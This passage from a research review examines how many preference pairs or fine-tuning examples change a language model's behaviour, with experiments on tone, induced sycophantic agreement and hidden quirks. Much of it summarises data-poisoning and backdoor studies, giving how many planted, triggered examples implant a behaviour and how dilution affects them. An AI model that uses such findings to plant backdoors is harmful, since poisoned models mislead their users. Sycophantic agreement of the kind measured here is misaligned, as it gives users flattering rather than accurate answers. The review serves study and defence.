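They suggest imperfect filtering as an explanation. Some training answers probably missed an opportunity to use an excluded quirk, and SFT trained the model to miss such opportunities too. In a preference pair, both answers missed the opportunity, so the omission cancelled out and the model learned only from the differences between them. The same cancellation could help a developer using flattery pairs, as long as any unwanted feature appears equally in both answers.

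The post doesn't report how many preference pairs were used. The SFT stage had also trained the model on text about the excluded quirks. DPO then trained it to act on what it had already learned, which may take far fewer pairs than teaching an unfamiliar behaviour.

### Favouritism that stayed within its topic

An SFT experiment on favouritism had the opposite outcome. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on about 4,000 examples to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and contradict users who didn't. The model learned to do this on the kinds of question it was trained on. But when they replaced fruit with film genres and asked about philosophy, its answers, averaged over three seeds, did not differ significantly from the untrained model's.

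They changed the taste and the subject together, so it is unclear which change stopped the habit. They had also chosen when to stop training based partly on 40 held-out questions. A rate near 50% measured on 40 questions has a 95% interval about 30 percentage points wide, which makes it hard to tell a good stopping point from a mediocre one.

In another run, three quarters of the examples showed disagreement. The model began to disagree more with everyone instead of learning to distinguish between users. Its agreement rate fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste, and from 72.0% to 67.0% with users who didn't. Training on flattery pairs in which the candid answer is always negative could have a similar effect, although this experiment used no rejected answers and so didn't test preference training.

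### A supervised comparison at four sizes

The clearest test of a narrow style across several dataset sizes also comes from SFT. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to answer in a conversational tone suited to speech. Each run used 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 examples and made five passes through them in batches of 32. An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which rewards short words and short sentences.

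The researchers trained small adapters of three sizes, using three learning rates and two levels of numerical precision for the frozen weights. The table gives the share of answers that were conversational with the largest adapter.

| Precision | Peak learning rate | No training | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1 × 10⁻³ | 21.6% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
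| 8-bit | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 22.0% | 77.5% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| 8-bit | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 22.4% | 32.0% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10⁻³ | 33.0% | 51.1% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| 16-bit | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32.6% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 82.3% |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 32.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 50.8% |

To reach 90%, the model needed 100 examples in the top row, 1,000 in the next three and more than 9,000 in the last two. The behaviour and the data were the same in every row. Five passes over 100 examples make at most 20 updates, so the weights could not change much at a low learning rate.

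Marquardt and Brule write that 100 examples brought most configurations above 90%. In their detailed results, only 3 of the 18 configurations of this model exceeded 90%. They speculate that rounding errors in the 8-bit weights may have prevented overfitting, but they didn't test this.

Conversational tone is particularly easy to train. Every training answer had a reading-ease score of at least 75, so the model could pass the test just by writing short sentences, whereas flattery has no such simple marker. The result still suggests that a model can learn a consistent style within 20 updates.

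### Pairs that do not display the behaviour

In all of these experiments, someone reading the training data could see the behaviour. Preference pairs can also change a behaviour that appears in none of them, because the two answers in a pair may differ in ways a reader doesn't notice.

One experiment tested whether a model can pick up the opinions of a country's people from their preferences in neutral conversations. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs for each country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about values or controversies. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B on each country's pairs, using DPO for three passes. They compared each model's answers to international survey questions with the answers given by people in each country.

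No model matched its own country reliably better than the others. The own-country advantage ranged from −0.033 for Chile to +0.022 for the United States on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and every 95% interval included zero. The US and UK models differed slightly on 3 of 22 style measures, such as the number of colons. Chance alone would produce about one such difference, and because each country had only one trained model, the rest could come from variation between training runs.

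Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found clear transfer of sycophantic agreement when using many more preference pairs. They studied the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model and the data that Ettinger and colleagues had used to train it, which included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

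They asked the model a multiple-choice question and, after it answered correctly, challenged the answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. They used 1,000 questions and 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" To make the rates comparable, they kept only questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first, so the questions are easy.

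The rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO on the full dataset, although the data contained almost no conversations of this kind. Only 11 pairs included a factual correction by the user, and in those pairs both answers complied with the request but differed in quality. The chosen answers also did not agree with users more in general. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

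*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference data and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, though ties were common. The largest differences in validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### The two models that wrote the answers

Blank and colleagues propose that the trained model learned the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. When challenged, Qwen3 32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced the trained model's rate to 0.6%, but its accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Some of that fall came from long answers that the test cut off before they reached a choice.

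They then trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates.

The size of the models that wrote the answers could explain the pattern about as well. The logarithm of the ratio between their parameter counts accounts for roughly 82% of the variation, when calculated from the rates that Blank and colleagues publish. Some results fit size better and others fit sycophancy better. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring the larger model's answers raised the trained model's rate to 24.5%. With two OLMo 2 models, preferring the answers of the smaller but more sycophantic one raised the rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger one's answers left it at 11.9%. The pairs may therefore pass on something that accompanies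 a gap in ability, as well as the writers' own sycophancy.

The transfer did not depend on DPO's loss. Blank and colleagues also tried ORPO, SimPO, KTO, IPO and two versions of APO. Rates with these six objectives ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, compared with 21.3% for SFT on the chosen answers. ORPO's rate was 44.1%, but its learning rate was eight times DPO's, so this doesn't show that each pair has a stronger effect under ORPO. The highest rate, from one version of APO, is unreliable because almost half of that model's replies contained no readable answer.

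Preference training need not increase sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored samples of training data for sycophancy, and the highest scores it lists are for SFT sets. A set of mathematics problems scored +0.072, while the highest-scoring preference set scored +0.024. Many of the sets come from Tulu 3. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that the sycophancy rate of the released Tulu 3 8B models fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When they kept the Tulu 3 prompts but took the answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

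### What a dose means for neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues also trained on random samples of the 125,000 pairs, which gives a rare series of preference-training doses for one behaviour.

| Pairs | Switches after a general challenge | Switches when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 97.7% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 98.1% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 98.0% |
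| 75,000 | 31.1% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% | 98.7% |

(The text of the paper gives 35% for the full set.)

The last column comes from six other challenges, such as "the answer is B". The starting model already gave in to these almost every time, so a study that used only them would have found no effect at any dose.

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a rise of 5 points took about 20,000 pairs, and a rise of 15 points took slightly more than 50,000. They report only one run at each size, so these figures cannot be treated as thresholds. Their intervals, about one point or less either way, account only for uncertainty from the test answers. Each run made a single pass through its pairs, so runs with more pairs also had more updates.

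A person can look at each of the 200 flattery pairs and decide whether it counts. Counted that way, this dataset contains almost no examples of sycophantic agreement. The number of pairs is meaningful only alongside their source. Here, one particular model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones. Using two other models gives a different curve, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses it.

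A simple calculation suggests why such a signal needs so many pairs. Suppose each pair pushes the behaviour in the intended direction by an average amount a, plus a random amount with standard deviation s that depends on what the pair is about. Over n pairs, the average pushes add up to na, while the random ones add up to about s√n. The intended push is twice the random one when

$$n = \left(\frac{2s}{a}\right)^2$$

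If the average push is 0.4 times the spread, as it might be for pairs written to oppose flattery, this takes 25 pairs. If the average push is 0.01 times the spread, this takes 40,000 pairs. Both ratios are invented, but the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so a signal 40 times weaker needs 1,600 times as many pairs.

If sycophantic agreement rose in proportion to the number of pairs, 600 of the Olmo pairs would raise it by about 0.1 points. The null result for the four countries is therefore weak evidence on whether such transfer exists.

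A diffuse signal is also hard to remove. Blank and colleagues used an established attribution method to find the pairs most responsible for sycophancy, but deleting 60,000 of them had little effect. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs found with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Blank and colleagues also tried to select the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs, but under the standard Olmo settings, training on these raised sycophancy no more than training on 25,000 random pairs.

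They infer that a developer could discard over 70% of the 260,000-pair dataset without affecting sycophancy, since 75,000 pairs were almost enough to match the released model. This holds only if all the pairs the developer keeps come from the two Qwen3 models. A random 75,000 pairs from the whole dataset would include about 36,000 from those models, and the other pairs had a weaker effect.

### The experiments side by side

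The table lists the experiments by dose, along with OpenAI's example of training a friendly tone. "Runs" means the training runs reported for each condition.

| Pairs | Behaviour | Model and method | Runs | Test set | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 to 9,000 SFT examples) | Conversational tone (Marquardt and Brule) | Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 1 | 1,000 questions | +1 to +74 points at 100 examples | None |
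| 400 | Friendly tone (OpenAI) | GPT-4.1 mini, DPO | 1 | 50 prompts | +0.45 on a scale from 0 to 4 | None |
| About 600 per country | Opinions of the raters' country | Qwen2.5 0.5B, DPO | 1 | Up to 2,556 survey questions | −0.033 to +0.022 in similarity | All include zero |
| About 1,000 | Less sycophancy (Khan and colleagues) | DPO | – | Persona and preference tests | 84% to 85% relative reduction | – |
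| 1,250 | ACT style (Tahir) | Llama 3.2 3B, ORPO | 1 | 150 simulated sessions | +2.69 points | 1.40 to 3.98 |
| Up to 2,700 | Accepting only correct suggestions (*TD-DPO*) | DPO variant | – | Up to 300 samples | 73.46% accuracy after training | – |
| 3,074 | Less sycophancy (*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*) | Qwen3 8B, DPO | 1 | Over 20,000 answers | −0.199 from the sycophantic version | None |
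| None (about 4,000 SFT examples) | Favouring users with the same tastes | Qwen3 14B, SFT | 3 seeds | 100 questions per group | No significant change on new topics | None |
| 10,000 to 125,000 | Sycophantic agreement (Blank and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 1 | 11,000 challenges | +1.8 to +25.6 points | ±0.7 to ±1.0 on each rate |
| Not stated | Hidden objective (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B, DPO | 1 | 100 prompts for each of 10 quirks | Rise on trained and excluded quirks | None in figures |

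### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train DPO or ORPO on one narrow behaviour at a series of doses from tens to thousands of pairs, with several seeds at each dose. One may exist under a description that is hard to search for. The nearest candidates each lack something essential:

- Feng and Yang covered 65 to 325 pairs, but the source of the pairs changed along with their number. They conclude that preference tuning works only with a large enough model and dataset, which three such different runs can't establish.
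- *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) varied the number of pairs from 10 to 50, but gave them to a model that wrote a set of instructions from them. The weights never changed. On one dataset, the instructions beat a DPO model in 93% of comparisons with 20 pairs and 27% with 30, so at these sizes a single result can be very misleading.
- The series from Blank and colleagues starts at 10,000 pairs and concerns a signal that no single pair displays. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a related study of pairs written by two fixed models, also works at a large scale, with 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each.

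An experiment that succeeds with the one number of pairs it tested gives an upper limit on how many are needed. In one experiment, Tahir's 1,250 replies measurably changed one model's therapy style, though perhaps 300 would have been enough. Experiments on tone, therapy and sycophancy, some using DPO and others ORPO, give several upper limits between 400 and about 3,000 pairs. This is good evidence that changing a single habit doesn't always take tens of thousands of pairs.

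The experiments do not establish a minimum number of preference pairs, because none of them shows a clearly targeted behaviour failing to appear after training on only a few pairs. Such failures may be common, since a developer who trains on 50 pairs and sees no effect has little reason to publish. The results in the table also cannot be combined into a dose-response curve, because the experiments used different models, measures and training settings.

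These experiments also can't show how often a given amount of data works, because most report only one training run per condition. The smallest number of preference pairs in the table that changed a behaviour is 400, so whether the 200 flattery pairs would be enough is untested.

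## When the relevant examples are a small part of a larger dataset

A developer might mix 200 flattery pairs into a general preference dataset to try to protect the model's other abilities. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, they would make up only 2%. If the effect depends on the number of relevant pairs, the 200 pairs should change the model about as much as they would alone. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the other 9,800 pairs weaken the effect, and the developer needs more flattery pairs whenever the dataset grows.

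An experiment can separate the effect of the number of relevant pairs from the effect of their share of the dataset only by changing one while holding the other fixed. Increasing the relevant pairs from 100 to 200 in a dataset of 10,000 doubles both.

Most measurements come from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in a training set to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Researchers deliberately vary the number of planted examples. Many researchers use a trigger, a fixed word or phrase that appears in the prompt of every planted example. The trained model should show the unwanted behaviour only when a prompt contains the trigger. Researchers call this hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor.

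### Planted pairs in DPO datasets

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, a study first released in 2024, trained models on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. Some of the pairs contained a trigger and rewarded the harmful answer. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of replies to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes of DPO:

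| Share planted | Number planted | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random pairs had no visible effect until they made up 4% of the data. When the researchers selected pairs for their influence on the model, 0.5% was enough to reach the same rating. That is about 212 pairs, close to the size of the flattery dataset, but the model had to train on them repeatedly. After two passes, the rating was only 2.09 with the selected 0.5%, compared with 1.99 with random pairs. The rating fell from 3.43 at 4% to 2.93 at 5%, which suggests that single ratings can vary by half a point by chance.

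Behaviour without a trigger was much harder to train in. With Mistral 7B, random pairs that had a trigger changed the model more than selected pairs that had none. Without a trigger, selected pairs making up 25% of the dataset (more than 10,000 pairs) had about the same effect as random pairs making up 50%.

The rest of the dataset probably explains the difference. When the planted pairs contain a trigger, no other pair contains it, so nothing in the data counteracts their effect. Without a trigger, most of the other pairs train the model in the opposite direction on the same kinds of prompt. At a share of 50%, the two groups roughly cancel.

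*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with DPO. In one set of experiments, 3% of the pairs contained a trigger and a chosen answer that mentioned a particular name, such as Tesla. The researchers measured how much more often the trained model mentioned that name when the trigger was present. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 81.9 in another. In Llama 3 8B, it was 5.6 points for Tesla and 86.1 for Trump, and changing only the trigger phrase produced increases for Tesla of between 5.1 and 96.6 points. The effect of a 3% share is therefore hard to predict without knowing the model, the behaviour and the trigger.

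The choice of preference loss made less difference. In a test that lowered the quality of Llama 2 7B's answers, average success was 30.0 points with DPO, between 27.6 and 28.6 with three other losses, and 22.7 with IPO. Fu and colleagues did not test ORPO.

They also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate f rose in a straight line with the share r. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the fitted line is log f = 143.37r − 7.41, which gives these rates:

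| Share of planted pairs | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention rate from the fitted line | 0.06% | 0.25% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 19% | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of planted data multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. This fits the one-parameter model of the DPO loss at low rates, where the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the rate. Under Fu and colleagues' equation, a 0.1% share of planted data would raise the mention rate only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This suggests that very small shares have little effect, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of planted data can substantially change a model.

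The line is best read as describing the early part of an S-shaped curve, because it can't hold over the whole range. For Trump and one of the Qwen models, it passes 100% at a share of 3.2%. For Tesla and the same model, it gives 6.5% at a share of 3%, where the measured rise was 64.8 points.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a less striking result from one pass of DPO on a dialogue dataset in which 10% of the pairs were planted. The attack succeeded on 30% of held-out prompts with a Pythia model and on 7% with a Qwen model. The experiment tested only one proportion of planted pairs, so it doesn't show how the success rate changes with that proportion.

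### The same count in a larger dataset

All these DPO experiments kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of relevant pairs and their share of the dataset rose together. Blank and colleagues reported sycophancy rates that allow a rough comparison with the number held fixed. The rate was 38.1% after training on the 125,000 Qwen pairs alone, and 31.6% when the same pairs were part of the full Olmo dataset of 260,000. Halving the share therefore reduced a 26-point effect by about 6 points. Each figure comes from one model, and some of the other pairs may have had a small effect of their own.

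The best evidence on how many examples are needed comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict ordinary text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

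The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a roughly 22-fold drop in share had little effect on the outcome.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well across this fourfold range.

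They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one pass on different numbers of planted examples, mixed with different amounts of ordinary instruction data, and took the median of five runs for each combination. The number of planted examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, and the amount of ordinary data had little effect. However, for each planted example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger that the assistant refused, so the model could always learn from the contrast between prompts with and without the trigger.

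The way training averages examples helps explain why the count matters. Each update uses the average gradient of the examples in a batch, so in a batch of eight, one flattery pair has a weight of one eighth, however many other batches there are. Over one pass, 200 flattery pairs therefore contribute as much in total as 25 batches made up entirely of such pairs. If the model trains on them alone, that contribution comes in 25 updates. If they are mixed with 9,800 other pairs, it is spread over about 190 of the 1,250 updates, with a smaller share in each.

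Common optimisers rescale updates, so examples could still have a different effect when they are concentrated in a few batches than when they are spread over many. In a further test, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and needed more planted examples to install the backdoor when the examples were packed densely into batches. They suggest that the backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on such examples, and that dense packing leaves fewer updates that contain them.

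### Examples that contradict each other

When planted examples use a trigger, no other examples in the dataset cover the prompts that contain it. For most behaviours that developers care about, other examples on the same prompts train the model towards different responses.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued pretraining small Qwen models on text that included false statements about capital cities. For each of 11 countries, they added 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 false statements to a text that already contained 465 true ones. They measured how strongly the model favoured the false capital over the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model with half a billion parameters, the average rose from 0.174 with 100 false statements to 0.613 with 1,000. Models given additional true statements instead stayed below 0.1.

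In a direct choice between the two capitals, the same model picked the false one 54.5% of the time with 500 false statements and 100% of the time with 1,000. Those false statements made up 52% and 68% of all statements about the country's capital, respectively. The turning point therefore came near where false statements began to outnumber true ones. Its exact location is uncertain because the sweep used one optimiser seed with three versions of the text.

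Far fewer false statements were enough when no other training text contradicted them. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on 128 false statements per country, along with background text that never mentioned those countries. Both models preferred the false capital for all 12 facts. These were single runs with larger models and a higher learning rate, so the lack of contradicting text is only one possible reason that fewer statements were enough.

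The effect could be strong on the direct question but much weaker on a related task. With 1,000 statements in the training data, the half-billion-parameter model always chose the false capital when asked directly, but in a guessing game that depended on the same fact, it led to the false capital only 21.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% after truthful training.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested a broader behaviour, also without a trigger. He used SFT to train Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He then asked the trained models questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would take more resources than their task required. He tested the same models with and without letting them reason in writing before answering. The table shows the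 change in the share of acceptable answers, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share | Harmful examples | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,500 | 0.0 | −4.7 | 8% |
| 50% | 3,000 | −0.9 | −15.0 | 25% |
| 75% | 4,500 | −1.2 | −30.4 | 42% |
| 90% | 5,400 | −8.7 | −36.1 | 51% |
| 100% | 6,000 | −12.1 | −42.9 | 54% |

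With reasoning on, the curve is flat up to 75% and then drops. Shares of 1%, 5% and 7.5% also had no detectable effect. With reasoning off, the same models get steadily worse as the share grows. The apparent threshold between 75% and 90% is therefore partly a product of the test setting. Training had already changed the models at lower shares, but reasoning kept most of the change out of their answers.

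Kaplan repeated the 75% dose with a new seed on Qwen, and the 100% dose on both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With reasoning on, the two Qwen runs gave −1.2 and −2.3 points at 75%, and −12.1 and −12.4 at 100%. Kaplan ran the other doses only once, including the 25% and 50% doses that determine much of the curve's shape. Each larger dose also contains all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

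When the SFT examples conflicted, the harmful share of the model's medical answers rose roughly in step with the harmful share of the training data. The measured share stayed lower, partly because the classifier missed about a quarter of harmful answers. Because correct answers made up the rest of the data, these results don't show what 1,500 harmful examples would do alone.

DPO should respond differently to a mixture, because with a small β it amplifies a majority instead of reproducing the proportions in the data. Its curve could therefore be much steeper around the middle than Kaplan's, but no experiment described here has measured this.

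### When more ordinary data strengthens the effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which ordinary data strengthened the effect of planted examples. If the effect depended only on the number of planted examples, their share of the dataset, or how much the other data opposed them, we would expect ordinary data to weaken it or leave it unchanged.

Their main experiment used SFT on lists of numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German continued number sequences for a user called Michael, producing "Michael lists" that contained no German words. Qwen3-8B without the instruction continued similar sequences for users with other names or no name, producing "plain lists". The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on a mixture of the two, then gave it everyday prompts such as "Tell me a short story" and measured how often it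 answered in German when the prompt mentioned Michael.

Training on number lists can change a student model's language because the teacher's outputs carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's instructions. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher can pick up these traces. This effect resembles the transfer of sycophancy through neutral preference pairs.

With 30,000 lists in total, the model never answered in German after training on plain lists alone. It answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were Michael lists, and never when all of them were. These figures are averages over three runs. In a second set of runs, with newly generated data and a slightly different training setting, the rate was 36.7% at a 30% share, and the highest average was 46.0%, at a 35% share. The rate rose and then fell in both sets of runs, but the height of the peak is uncertain.

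The researchers found a similar result when they kept the number of Michael lists fixed at 5,000. After training on those lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 plain lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time. Training on the Michael lists alone for the same number of updates still gave 0%, so the extra updates can't explain the increase.

#### The proposed mechanism

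In a dataset made up only of Michael lists, the name and the task of continuing a sequence always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the traces of German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model associates the traces with the task, because the format of the request and the answer is a much larger feature than a name. Everyday questions don't involve number sequences, so the German never appears in the answers to them. Adding plain lists, which have the same task without the traces, rules out the task and leaves the name.

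They express this idea with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. For n_p Michael lists and n_c plain lists, the fraction of the German habit that carries over to everyday questions mentioning Michael is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The constant a measures how strongly the penalty discourages the model from using the task, and c measures the same for the name. The value of a is much smaller than that of c. The number q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the ordinary examples match the planted ones. The first fraction in the denominator shrinks as Michael lists are added, and the second shrinks as matching plain lists are added. The habit carries over only if both fractions are small.

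With the illustrative values that the researchers use for their graph, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Michael lists | Plain lists | L | Measured rate of German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 58.7%, then 36.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

The close match in the second row means little, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and L is not a rate of German answers. The formula's shape is more informative. For a fixed total and q = 1, it peaks when about half the lists are Michael lists. A peak at 30% would require a q of about 0.18, which seems low for prompts that differ mainly in the name.

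Two further tests support the idea that the model needs both a trigger and a contrast. Removing the names from every example lowered the rate of German to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. Replacing all the plain lists with general instruction data also resulted in 0% German.

The effect also appeared outside hidden traces, in an experiment where the planted examples gave archaic names for birds. The researchers measured how often the trained model wrote like someone from the 19th century. Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of answers to Michael after training on 600 of these examples alone, and in 71.9% after training on the same examples plus 20,000 modern bird names. The true rates are probably lower because the AI judge was lenient. When a human rater checked 220 answers that the judge had accepted from another model, the rater agreed with only 55.5%.

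#### What happens at larger doses

The fall to zero at a 100% share turned out to depend on the size of the dataset. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on Michael lists alone, in increasing numbers, with ten passes each:

| Michael lists, no plain lists | Runs | Average of each run's highest rate of German |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 26% |
| 75,000 | 3 | 52% |
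| 100,000 | 7 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 100% |

Gemma can therefore learn the habit without any contrast, but it needs far more examples. With 30,000 lists in total, its curve rises and then falls as the share of Michael lists grows, like Qwen's. With 100,000, the one run that used only Michael lists still ended at 74%. Qwen3-8B showed no such recovery within the range tested, and 100,000 Michael lists alone never gave more than 4%. The ridge formula can't account for the Gemma result, because its prediction without plain lists stays near 3% however many Michael lists there are.

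These runs also separate the number of distinct examples from the amount of training. Gemma never answered in German after fifty passes over 15,000 lists, but did so 52% of the time after ten passes over 75,000, which takes the same number of updates. Repetition did much less harm when plain lists were present. Qwen reached 84% after one pass over 50,000 Michael lists and 1,000,000 plain ones, and between 72% and 77% after ten passes over 5,000 Michael lists and 100,000 plain ones.

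Training also requires a minimum number of relevant examples. After training on 400 Michael lists alongside 100,000 plain lists, Qwen gave no German answers. The rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 Michael lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. Results at the low end vary between runs. When the researchers trained three more models with 500 Michael lists and the same batch size, the models' highest rates were 30%, 0% and 0%. With smaller batches, all nine runs gave 0%.

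When the number of Michael lists was near the minimum, heavy dilution also removed the effect. With 500 Michael lists, two runs reached 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 plain lists, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. With 1,500 Michael lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 plain lists. A fixed number of examples can therefore still work under heavy dilution if it is well above the minimum, which may be why the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments worked equally well in small and large datasets.

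### From planted examples to ordinary preference pairs

The 200 flattery pairs have no trigger, so what matters most is how the rest of the dataset affects flattery. If the two answers in every other pair flatter equally, those pairs neither encourage nor discourage flattery, and the count of 200 should matter much more than the 2% share. The evidence for this comes mainly from SFT and pretraining, but it fits the way DPO adds up the effects of individual pairs and the rough comparison from the Olmo data.

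General datasets are unlikely to be evenly balanced between flattery and candour, and early in DPO training each pair that rewards flattery cancels one that rewards candour. Suppose that 300 of 9,800 general pairs reward flattery and 200 reward candour. The general data then has a net effect of 100 pairs towards flattery, so adding the 200 new pairs leaves a net effect of only 100 pairs towards candour. A developer can estimate these numbers by scoring a sample of the general pairs for flattery before mixing. The calculation assumes that all pairs differ in flattery by about the same amount, and it becomes less accurate as training proceeds.

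The lowest counts in this research probably don't apply to flattery, because both the 212 selected pairs and the 250 documents relied on a trigger that appeared in no other example. Flattery can appear in a reply to almost any request for feedback, and no single phrase identifies the prompts where it matters. The experiments without triggers needed hundreds or thousands of examples when other examples in the dataset favoured the opposite behaviour.

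The rise and fall with share also depends on a trigger, and nobody appears to have tested it with preference pairs. It may be weaker with them, because a plain list in SFT teaches the model to answer normally when the name is missing, but a general DPO pair whose two answers are equally flattering does not.

The subject of the pairs can still become an accidental trigger. Suppose all 200 flattery pairs concern novels, and the general pairs reward praise on other subjects. The combined data would then reward candour about novels and praise elsewhere, so adding the general pairs could confine the model's candour to novels.

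## How much results differ between training runs

Clarke and colleagues did three training runs with 500 Michael lists, and the runs peaked at 30%, 0% and 0% German. A single run can therefore suggest either that a dose works or that it fails. A difference between two doses means little if runs at the same dose differ by as much.

### What changes when a developer repeats a run

Five things can differ between two attempts at the same small experiment:

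- the order in which training goes through the pairs
- the random starting values of the adapter
- the particular pairs that the developer collected
- the answers that the trained model happens to write during the test
- the judge's verdicts on those answers

The order of the pairs matters because some updates change the weights more than others. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a pair in the last batch moves the weights less than a pair in the middle. One pass over 200 pairs in batches of ten makes only 20 updates, which leaves little chance for these differences to average out.

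LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, multiplies two small matrices together. One starts at zero and the other at random values, so the model behaves identically before training whatever the seed, but the random matrix limits the directions that the first updates can take. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied data order and initial weights separately in SFT and found that they contributed similar amounts of variation. The variation was larger on small datasets. On two of them, runs often did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

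Test answers vary because models usually sample their words at random. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, doesn't fully remove the variation. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. Nine answers went from right to wrong, and six went from wrong to right. Much of this variation came from the way servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a further test, 16 answers switched between right and wrong when 64 requests were in progress at once, and 4 did when the requests ran one at a time.

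Repeating a test on the same trained models can give a different result. Xu and colleagues ran a test three times on the same stored models to measure how self-training had changed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The measured changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. The second was statistically significant, but the other two runs did not support it.

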